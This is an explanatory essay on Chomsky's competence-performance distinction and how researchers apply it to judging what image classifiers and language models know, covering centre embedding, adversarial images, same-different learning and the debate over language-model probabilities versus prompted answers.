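# Chomsky's competence-performance distinction and judging what AI systems know

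## What did Chomsky mean by competence and performance?

The distinction between competence and performance separates what a person knows from what the person does with that knowledge on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave it its standard form in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where competence is "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance is "the actual use of language in concrete situations". When a fluent English speaker loses track of a long sentence, performance has failed, but the failure alone does not show that the speaker lacks a rule of English.

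Psychologists later extended the distinction beyond language to the study of infants and animals, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of humans and machines need it too. In this wider sense, competence is the knowledge or internal capacity that underlies an ability, considered separately from the conditions in which it is used. Performance is what a system does, which depends on its competence and on everything else that affects its behaviour. A performance constraint is a limit, such as a short memory, that can make a system fail even when it has the competence to succeed. Researchers now disagree about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, make errors because they lack knowledge or because something prevents them from using it.

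### The ideal speaker-listener

Chomsky held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener, an imaginary person who knows the language perfectly, never suffers from a short memory, distraction or slips of the tongue, and lives in a community where everyone speaks alike. Behaviour would directly reflect knowledge of the language only in such a person, because nothing else would affect it. Real speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan halfway through a sentence, so a recording of it reflects both what the speaker knows and many other influences.

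The linguist therefore has to infer the underlying system of rules from mixed evidence. Chomsky thought that a child learning the language faces the same problem. In a note to the book, he wrote that his kind of linguistics uses performance as data, together with speakers' intuitions, to find out about competence.

The theory of a speaker's competence is a generative grammar, an explicit set of rules that assigns a structure to every sentence of the language. Chomsky used "generative" roughly as mathematicians do, and he complained that many readers misunderstood it. The formula 2*n* generates the even numbers, but it does not describe how anybody counts them. Similarly, the steps by which a grammar derives a sentence are not the steps a speaker takes to produce it or a listener takes to understand it. The speaker's and listener's steps belong to a theory of performance, which would include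 the grammar as one component alongside memory, attention and other factors.

Linguists also can't learn the rules just by asking speakers. Chomsky argued that most of the rules lie far below consciousness and that people can be wrong about their own knowledge. Someone may sincerely deny ever ending a sentence with a preposition, then do it a minute later. He compared this to vision. A theory of vision explains what people see and how they see it. People's statements about what they see are evidence for the theory, sometimes very good evidence, but they are not what the theory explains.

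### Grammatical and acceptable sentences

Chomsky needed separate words for a sentence that the rules allow and a sentence that people find easy. He called the former grammatical, which is a matter of competence. A sentence is acceptable, which is a matter of performance, if it sounds natural and a listener understands it at once, without working it out on paper. One of his pairs shows how far the two can come apart:

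- "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about"
- "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up"

The rules of English give both sentences an interpretation in exactly the same way, but the lower one is clumsy because "up" comes so long after "called". The contrast is sharper in another pair. Listeners cope well enough with "quite a few of the students who you met who come from New York ...", but they have real trouble with "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is a friend ...".

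Chomsky argued that adding a rule to forbid the unacceptable sentences would not solve the problem, because they are unacceptable due to their overall shape, not any particular rule. Limiting how often a rule may apply would not work either, since a sentence can become unacceptable through several different rules that each apply once.

Psychologists can test whether a sentence is acceptable, for instance by measuring how fast and how accurately people recall it, but Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical. Calling a sentence grammatical when hardly anyone can follow it is therefore a theoretical claim, and it needs some support from outside the rules themselves.

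### A centre-embedded sentence, step by step

The usual example is centre embedding, the placing of a clause inside another clause, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died." The linguist Anna Maria Di Sciullo sets out the rules that produce such sentences in *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. With S for a sentence or clause, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and V for a verb, they are:

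$$S \rightarrow NP\ VP \qquad NP \rightarrow NP\ S \qquad VP \rightarrow V\ NP$$

Each arrow means "may consist of". Another rule, VP → V, covers verbs that take no object, such as "died". The rules then produce the sentence as follows.

1. S → NP VP supplies the frame, a subject and its verb: *the mouse died*.
2. NP → NP S attaches a clause to the subject. That clause is *the cat bit the mouse*.
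3. The same rule applies again, this time to *the cat*, and attaches *the dog chased the cat*.
4. A further operation deletes the repeated nouns, which leaves *the mouse* [*the cat* [*the dog chased*] *bit*] *died*.

The rule NP → NP S has applied twice. English speakers have no trouble when it applies once ("The mouse the cat bit died"), and the rule doesn't limit how many times it can apply. But a listener hears the words one at a time.

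| Words heard | Subjects still waiting for a verb | What the listener can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse | mouse | – |
| the cat | mouse, cat | – |
| the dog | mouse, cat, dog | – |
| chased | mouse, cat | The dog chased the cat |
| bit | mouse | The cat bit the mouse |
| died | none | The mouse died |

By the sixth word, the listener has to remember three subjects without yet knowing what any of them did. The verbs then arrive in reverse order, so the listener must also remember which subject came last. "The dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died" reports the same events, but the listener never has to remember more than one subject while waiting for its verb.

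With pencil and paper, a reader can overcome the difficulty without learning any new rule of English. The reader first crosses out "the dog chased", the one place where a subject stands next to its verb, which leaves "The mouse the cat bit died". Crossing out "the cat bit" then leaves "The mouse died".

In Chomsky's terms, a phrase is nested in a larger one if the larger phrase has words on both sides of it. It is self-embedded if the two phrases are also of the same type, as when a relative clause is in the middle of another relative clause. He observed that nesting makes sentences harder to understand, and self-embedding makes them harder still. Sentences that branch only to the right, like "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", can keep getting longer without becoming clearly harder to understand.

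Finite memory explains part of this. A listening device with a fixed amount of memory can process right-branching and left-branching sentences of any length, but sentences with enough nesting will exceed its capacity. Finite memory does not explain why self-embedding is especially hard, because it would be no harder for such a device than other nesting. Chomsky suggested that listeners have a separate procedure for analysing each kind of phrase and struggle to start a procedure that is already running. This was speculation, and he admitted in a note that the observations behind it were untested.

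He was firmer about a rival theory of memory from the linguist Victor Yngve, who supposed that speakers and listeners always settle the large structures of a sentence before the small ones. Chomsky objected that, on this theory, lists such as "John, Bill, Tom, and several of their friends" should strain memory as nested clauses do, but they are among the easiest structures. Explanations that appeal to memory can therefore be tested by checking whether the sentences they predict to be hard really are.

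### When an error does not count against competence

Chomsky had already worked out the general form of this reasoning with the psychologist George Miller in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963), which compares two imaginary devices. One stores all the rules of arithmetic but has too little working space for long calculations. The other has rules only for the short calculations that the first can manage. They get the same sums right and fail at the same ones. If both are given more working space, the first improves "without additional instruction", but the second does not improve until an engineer redesigns it. A person who knows how to multiply but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their head resembles the first device.

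They put the same argument about language in mathematical form. Let *G* be the grammar that a listening device stores, and let *m* be the greatest depth of self-embedding the device can handle, which measures its working space. The mouse sentence has depth two, because one clause sits in the middle of a second, which sits in the middle of a third. A device with *m* = 2 can handle it but a device with *m* = 1 can't, even though both store the same *G*. For each sentence generated by a grammar of the simple kind they considered, a device with a large enough *m* can handle it.

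An error is excusable, then, when a limit independent of the missing knowledge explains it and easing that limit removes it. Without such a limit, a theorist could label any unwelcome result "performance". The error must also disappear when the limit is eased, because otherwise the behaviour fits the device with the smaller set of rules just as well. Easing the limit must not teach the rule, or the improvement would show only that the person has now learned it.

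There is good evidence that the limit in the standard example, embedded sentences, is independent of grammar. In *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (1977), Larkin and Burns read lists of four to ten items to students at the University of Maryland. The students had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on inward, just as a listener must pair the subjects and verbs of an embedded sentence. Some students heard digits, others heard nouns and verbs, and others heard real embedded sentences and had to restate them as simple ones. Larkin and Burns scored how efficiently people paired the items they recalled, with 1 as a perfect score. From the shortest lists to the longest, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.57 for digits and from 0.87 to 0.51 for sentences. Pairing went wrong at a comparable rate when no grammar was involved, and Larkin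 and Burns concluded that overloaded memory seems enough to explain the difficulty. They allowed that some students may have treated the sentences as lists too, which would make the two results look more alike than they are.

The evidence for recovery is weaker. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, gave one group structured example sentences before testing them on more complex ones. Many in that group identified who did what to whom without a mistake, while people without the aids scored close to the minimum. But examples that help a reader discover a structure may well count as instruction. Larkin and Burns, reviewing earlier experiments, report that teaching people the structure did not help radically, and that written memory aids together with time to rehearse helped somewhat. That fits Chomsky's account, though much less clearly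 than the case of arithmetic does.

### Objections to the distinction

Some linguists accepted the facts about centre embedding and attributed the limit to the grammar. Peter Reich argued that English permits only one level of centre embedding and that people do not produce sentences with two. Geoffrey Sampson recalls in *From central embedding to empirical linguistics* (1996) that he too once taught that such sentences do not occur. At a seminar, his colleague Anne De Roeck asked whether he didn't find that "sentences that people you know produce are easier to understand". Sampson was well into his answer before he noticed that her question had two levels of embedding. He later collected examples of such sentences from newspapers, a children's adventure story, a student's essay and a marble inscription in Pisa.

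These examples are strong evidence against Reich's one-level rule. They fit better with a memory limit, whose effects can be gradual, and Larkin and Burns found a steady decline with length rather than a sudden break. Sampson concluded that linguists of every school, including Chomsky's, had trusted their intuitions about what people say without checking them.

Dell Hymes, a linguist and anthropologist, objected that Chomsky's notion of competence covers too little. Speakers also know when to speak, when to keep quiet, and what is polite to say to whom. Hymes called this broader knowledge communicative competence. In *The scope of sociolinguistics*, published by the Social Science Research Council, he remarked that what linguists normally call "linguistic theory" is only a theory of grammar. He kept the idea of competence but extended it beyond grammar. For Hymes, a grammatical but rude request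 can show that the speaker lacks some of this knowledge, while Chomsky might treat it as a matter of use.

Usage-based linguists, such as Joan Bybee, go further and reject any separation between knowledge and use. They argue that a speaker's grammar develops from the particular phrases the speaker has heard and said, and keeps changing as the speaker hears and says more. Frequent combinations become easier to use and more firmly established in that speaker's grammar. In their view, there is therefore no fixed system for linguists to uncover by setting aside the noise in everyday speech.

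The standard defense of the ideal speaker-listener is that every science idealizes. Chomsky wrote that where many factors interact, the study of language is "no different from empirical investigation of other complex phenomena". Physicists, for example, study motion on a frictionless plane although no such plane exists. This answers the complaint that the ideal speaker-listener is a fiction. It is less effective against usage-based linguists, who hold that use alters grammar, because friction does not alter the law of gravity. The comparison also implies that a linguist who blames memory for an error should be able to measure memory separately, as physicists can measure friction.

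### Language models, probabilities and prompts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Engineers train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence:

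$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the *i*th word, and the bar means "given the words before it". Suppose a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.001 as a first word, "bark" 0.2 after "Dogs", and "loudly" 0.1 after "Dogs bark". The three-word sequence then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.00002.

The idea is older than Chomsky's book. Miller and Chomsky discussed models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, using counts from real text. One such model produced "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". They objected that grammar can link words that are too far apart for this method. One of their sentences begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and ends "are from California", with enough words in between that "are" comes fifteen words after "people", the plural noun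 it agrees with. A table of every fifteen-word sequence from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words would need 10⁴⁵ entries. Present-day models are neural networks, which compute the probabilities from the preceding text instead of using such a table, and can take in many thousands of words of it.

Chomsky also called the probability of a sentence "an utterly useless notion", arguing that nearly all good sentences are so rare that their frequency is indistinguishable from zero. This is true if probability is estimated by counting how often a sentence occurs, but a language model can assign a usable probability even to a sentence that nobody has written before. That probability still depends on more than grammar, since long sentences and sentences with rare words get low probabilities even when they are grammatical.

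Researchers reduce this problem with minimal pairs. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in one feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not, as in "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". They have the same length and nearly all the same words, so if a model reliably gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability across many pairs with different vocabulary, that is evidence that it registers subject-verb agreement. Comparing the probabilities this way is called direct probability measurement.

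The other way is to ask the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences is better English. Such a question is called a metalinguistic prompt, a prompt being the text that a person gives a model to continue or answer. The researcher then scores the model's answer, which depends on how the model handles the question as well as the two sentences.

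## How can a test show what a machine knows?

Psychologists who study infants and animals cannot ask their subjects what they know, and the tasks they use instead may be hard for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare humans with machines have the same problem and have mostly ignored it. He was writing about image classifiers, programs that label a picture as, for example, a "school bus". Most are convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture for small features such as edges and combine these into larger ones.

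Image classifiers can match people on ordinary photographs but still make errors that no person would. One labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplow. Some researchers took such errors as evidence that machines process images quite differently from people. Firestone replied that two systems with similar competence will still behave differently if their performance constraints differ. He called for species-fair comparisons, tests that either put both systems under the same constraints or make allowances for the constraints each one has.

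### Infants and a chimpanzee

Infants drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Perhaps they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps they know it but have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists stage a puppet show in which an object either rests on a surface or floats in the air, and they measure how long the infant looks. Infants look longer at the floating object. If a longer look means surprise, this suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Poor hand control can't explain the result, because the infants only have to look.

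A test that accommodates a performance constraint can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not start speaking English, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. One research team therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the rules for building complex sentences. Since speech was no longer an obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

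### Giving machines human limits

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine err. Often it is a photograph altered too faintly for people to notice, but enough to change the machine's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Firestone objected that such errors may reveal more about eyes than about minds, because people might respond to the same alterations if they could see them. A fair test would therefore limit the machine's input to roughly what a human eye can detect.

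Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this with ten image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They placed a model of the retina in front of each one to blur the outer parts of a picture as the eye does. They searched for changes that would make all ten classifiers give a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Then 38 people classified the pictures, seeing each for about 63 to 71 milliseconds.

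People made more errors on the altered pictures, but any alteration might make a picture harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its general character but broke its alignment with the picture. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the upright alteration than with the inverted one. In a further test, people saw a picture of something else, such as an airplane altered towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they chose the label the picture had been altered towards. The same happened when the choice was between spider and snake, or between broccoli and cabbage.

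The effect on people was small, and those with no time limit were generally not fooled. The experiment also doesn't isolate the contribution of the model retina, because the alterations were large enough to notice and had to fool ten classifiers at once, and people saw the pictures only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the retina and the number of classifiers mattered, but checked this only informally, on a few example images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that subtle alterations can influence people too.

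### Giving people machine limits

An image classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list. AlexNet, an influential early example, assigns one of 1,000 labels even when the picture shows no object. Other researchers had produced abstract patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as bagels or pinwheels, which they described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people would choose the same labels as the machine if they also had to pick from a list.

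About 200 people saw 48 of these patterns, each with two labels below it. One was the machine's label, and the other was picked at random from the labels for the other patterns. They guessed which label the machine had given and were right 74% of the time. In a harder version, the alternative was the machine's own second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel". Other groups chose from all 48 labels at once.

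Zhou and Firestone suggested that the machine's answers seem bizarre partly because it cannot qualify them. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for a dog, but a classifier has to return "dog" or some other label.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine than the headline figures suggest. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. That share was close to 90% with all 48 labels, but it included people who matched the machine on only two of the 48 patterns. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the machine by this measure. None of the 335 participants in the 48-label experiments matched it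 on even half the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternatives people could choose from. AlexNet had labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the alternatives are random, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing curve. Across ten such patterns, people's agreement with AlexNet fell almost to chance, although AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

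| Experiment | Labels offered | Agreement with the machine | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Machine's label and three random ones | 50% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Machine's label and three similar-looking ones | 28.5% | 25% |

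In another experiment, they generated new patterns resembling television static. People did no better than chance on any of them.

Firestone was a reviewer of this critique, and the published reviews include a long defence of the 2019 paper. According to the defence, the paper was meant only to refute the claim that the patterns were totally unrecognizable, and even the reanalysis found above-chance agreement in every original experiment. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, nobody can call the diet completely ineffective, however little each person loses. Another objection was that Dujmović and colleagues had picked the competing labels by eye, so other people would naturally find those labels tempting. The defence disputed the explanation of the result for the static patterns, but not the result itself, which it attributed to the limits of human eyesight.

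Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 paper had claimed more than this, including "surprisingly universal agreement". They also doubted that eyesight was the main explanation, because classifiers make errors after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

The results do support the modest claim that the patterns have some meaning to people, and that a fixed list of labels partly explains why the machine's answers are odd. But people seem to have used a colour or a curve to rule out unsuitable labels, which is weak evidence that they and the classifier recognise objects in the same way.

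### Choosing a different task for each system

Identical test conditions can be unfair. Psychologists who compare how rats and adult humans learn from rewards give the rats water and the humans money, because money doesn't reward rats. Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines sometimes need different materials too.

His example begins with an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who tested how small a patch of a photograph can be before people no longer recognise the object. People can recognise an airplane from a patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy drops steeply if the patch is any smaller. Classifiers' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on indivisible "atoms of recognition" and that machines do not.

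However, Ullman and colleagues had found those patches by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search using a machine's responses instead, and the machine's accuracy then fell sharply too. People and machines still depend on different parts of a picture, but Firestone considers this less important than the difference Ullman and colleagues had claimed.

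Funke and colleagues also showed that a correct answer can be misleading. They trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, while people scored 88% on the same kind of image. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width. A second network, which could use only small patches of the image, still scored close to 90%, because a loose end on a short line usually meant that the outline was open. A network can therefore score high on this test without grasping what a closed outline is. Funke and colleagues did not conclude that the first network lacked the concept, and cited Firestone's point that similar competence can produce different behaviour.

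### Same and different

Firestone thought that one failure did show missing competence. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need about six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

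Firestone looked for an explanation other than a lack of ability for the gap between people and the networks, and found none. Human limits could not explain it, because people did better than the networks, and Kim and colleagues had ruled out differences in visual sharpness. The labels could not explain it, since people and networks had the same two. The drawings did not obviously favour humans either, as ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He compared the networks to the chimpanzee Nim, but said another test might still reveal the ability.

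The next results were mixed. Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that convolutional networks could learn the relation for shapes like those in their training images but did much worse with other kinds of shape, as Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) recount in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. Tartaglini and colleagues (2023) had more success with transformers, a newer type of network, after training them extensively on photographs.

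Gupta and colleagues went back to the designs that Kim and colleagues had tested and changed only the method of training. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the network's adjustable numbers, φ, that makes the total error as small as possible:

$$\sum_t L_t(\phi)$$

Here *L*ₜ is the network's error on one type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which looks instead for a good starting point, θ, from which the network can learn any of the types quickly:

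$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the network's setting after one step of learning on that type of shape, and α controls the size of the step. In each round of training, the network took this step using four to ten labelled images and then classified three new ones of the same type. A starting point that suited only arrows would score badly on polygons, so the method may favour what all the types have in common.

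Both methods used the same images. With ordinary training, the networks scored close to 50% on most types of shape, which is what guessing would give. With meta-learning, the network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect, although one with two layers still scored at chance on most types. Gupta and colleagues then left each type of shape out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. The network scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten types and beat chance even on the hardest.

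This overturns Kim and colleagues' broad conclusion that such networks have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. It does not show that their nine networks from 2018 already knew the relation, because Gupta and colleagues had to train theirs differently. The 2018 networks probably did lack the competence, but their design did not prevent them from acquiring it. Firestone's comparison with Nim therefore no longer holds, because Nim's case concerned the capacity to learn.

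Firestone was more willing to accept retraining as evidence in another case. Many image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, and it began to classify by shape. Firestone inferred that such networks could have used shape all along, but their original training had not required it. If retraining can reveal a hidden ability there, it is hard to see why it could not also do so for "same" and "different".

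### Anthropofabulation

A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates the humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias anthropofabulation, which he defines as treating human abilities as the standard for intelligence while also exaggerating how well humans perform. Researchers have, for instance, tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then credited the children's better results to superior minds, overlooking how much the children's surroundings had helped.

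Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that machines need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests counting the episode as tens of thousands of examples, rather than the one that common sense might count. By the same reasoning, the contrast between six examples for people and a million for a network is misleading, since the people already had years of visual experience. The network's failure to beat chance after a million examples still counts against it.

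Buckner also questions whether every adversarial example produces a real error. He cites experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well. The networks may therefore be using features that help to identify objects, even if people can't see them. However, his claim that people can predict a machine's labels "with high accuracy" is too strong, because it relies on Zhou and Firestone, who found only 10% agreement when people chose among 48 labels.

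He also has a reservation about Firestone's approach. Researchers can define a competence in different ways, so an apparent dispute about facts may be about which abilities matter. A classifier that relies on fur texture can recognise a cat if that means giving the right label, but it may fail if recognition means knowing the animal's shape.

### When to stop looking for excuses

Firestone asks researchers who study machines to do as developmental psychologists do and test for performance constraints, or argue that the constraints do not matter, before treating a failure as a deep difference. He does not say how many constraints they must rule out. Any failure might disappear under "some even more accommodating test", as he concedes about Nim, so a determined defender of a machine could keep proposing new tests. Even a careful search may not find the right answer. In 2020 Firestone considered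 visual sharpness, the choice of labels and the suitability of the drawings, but a change in the training method later made the difference.

Researchers can also give too much help. A short list of labels lets people reach the machine's answer by elimination, and retraining can give a network an ability it did not have. Firestone offers no general rule for separating help that reveals knowledge from help that supplies it. Miller and Chomsky's condition, that the improvement must come without further instruction, would exclude retraining, but researchers would still have to decide how many other obstacles to remove before they accept that the knowledge is missing.

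## Do language models have a competence apart from their performance?

Firestone's rules for fair tests assume that a machine can know more than it shows. The linguist Roni Katzir denies that this is true of language models. He argued this in 2023 in reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that these models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*.

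### Katzir's argument

People often recover from their mistakes without learning new grammar. A reader who gets lost in a centre-embedded sentence may follow it on a second reading, and a writer who puts "are" where "is" belongs will often correct it. Katzir argues that language models do nothing similar. He sees no separation between what models know and what they do, so "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a model's internal numbers and the preceding text determine the probability of every possible next word, and that the model computes these probabilities whenever anyone uses it.

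Katzir's example was the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". He asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, what the mouse and the cat did. The correct answer is that the mouse sang and the cat taught the mouse. GPT-3.5 called the sentence grammatical but nonsensical and offered two readings, including one in which the cat painted a dog. Katzir told it to think a bit longer, and it gave the same verdict. He used GPT-3.5 because its successor, GPT-4, generally got such sentences right.

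Katzir also argues that language models track how likely a sentence is and have no separate measure of whether it is grammatical. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is grammatical but improbable. "The key to the cabinets were missing" is ungrammatical, but people do say sentences like it. Speakers can tell the two properties apart, whereas language models, as he put it in the lecture, "only output probabilities".

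The fixed link between input and output does not show whether a language model has a competence separate from its performance. Miller and Chomsky's imaginary calculator, which stores all the rules of arithmetic but has too little working space, would also give the same answer to the same sum every time. Katzir's other claim, that more time and resources never help, would count against a separate competence if true.

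His point about likelihood is partly right. Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. But minimal pairs hold most such influences constant. On pairs much like Katzir's sentence about the cabinets, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular one. People produce the right verb in such sentences 85% of the time. GPT-2 may not represent correctness as such, but grammar affects its probabilities, and researchers can separate that effect from word frequency.

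### Probabilities and answers

Hu and Levy suggested that if language models have a competence, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences, and that their answers to questions are performance. A model might assign a lower probability to "Every child have studied" than to "Every child has studied" and still fail to identify the error when asked.

They compared direct probability measurement with three differently worded metalinguistic prompts. They tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

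| Task | Material | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items | The most likely next word |
| Compare two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | The likelier of the two |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs, one sentence at a time | Whether it is good English |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs, both sentences together | Which is better English |

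The direct method gave the best results in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when the prompt was an instruction. Models that did better than chance at judging sentences did better still when the prompt included both sentences in a pair. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar.

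That conclusion affects some of Katzir's own evidence. In 2023 he also asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English, and he took its wrong choice as evidence of a gap in its knowledge. But he had other evidence, since he and two colleagues had already reported that four models failed on the same rule.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point from grammar to tests of whether a model can follow a story character's mistaken beliefs. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

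But it is doubtful that these probabilities are the competence itself. Hu and Levy ran a smaller trial in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model. On sentence comparisons, measuring probabilities directly scored 0.6 and prompting scored 0.8. If the probabilities are the competence, the model performed better than its competence allowed. Hu and Levy suggested that a model optimised for English may need some preceding Chinese text to assign probabilities to a Chinese sentence properly. If so, the probability of a sentence without context is also an imperfect test. Futrell and Mahowald treat a sentence's probability much as psychologists treat reading times, as a measurement that reflects grammar along with length, word frequency and plausibility. On that view, probabilities are still performance, though they are often better evidence of competence than answers are.

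### Competence under fair conditions

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, do not tie competence to any one measurement. They define it as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, which are conditions where nothing unrelated to the ability gets in its way. Their term for a performance constraint is "auxiliary factor", and they describe three kinds:

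- **Added task demands.** The test also requires some other ability, as when a metalinguistic prompt requires a model to report on grammar as well as register it.
- **Limited computation.** The model cannot do enough processing before it has to answer.
- **Interference.** The model contains a mechanism that can solve the problem, but another mechanism disrupts it.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues use the word "competence" for a separate distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They divide linguistic competence into formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. A model may have or lack either, so the division does not show whether a given error comes from missing knowledge or from a performance constraint.

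The clearest case of interference comes from modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on some of these sums and tested it on others. It first memorised the sums it had seen. It then formed a method that works for any sum, but the memorised answers continued to spoil its test results until later training removed them.

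For example, suppose the network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the general method adds two points to the correct answer, "2", while leftovers from memorised sums add three points to "7". The network therefore answers "7", although its general method is sound and would have produced "2" on its own.

Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that a competence so easily disrupted is merely fragile. They argue that the general method is a distinct part of the network, which researchers can isolate and show to work. This evidence is essential because Nanda and colleagues' network improved only with further training, so its later success alone would not show that it already had the method.

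In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) had earlier judged that such competition between mechanisms matches Chomsky's distinction more closely than the effects of prompts and test conditions do. The competition resembles a slip of the tongue, in which a speaker knows the right word but another comes out first.

### More time to compute

Limited computation bears most directly on Katzir's argument. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each word. They can carry out a longer sequence of steps only by writing words and reading them back. Katzir's instruction to think longer therefore did little to help GPT-3.5, which wrote an apology and repeated its verdict without working through the sentence.

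Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model, designed by Geiping and colleagues, that refines its internal state over as many rounds as the user chooses before it produces a word. The test sentence describes someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who has to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". The blank must be "glow sticks", since larger jars wouldn't help if the jars were too big. After a few rounds the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but with more rounds "glow sticks" moved clearly ahead. Only the number of rounds had changed. A single sentence with two options proves little, but Geiping and colleagues had found that extra rounds also raised the model's scores on whole sets of reasoning problems.

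Engineers train most reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, a text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that letting a model write a longer chain raised its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

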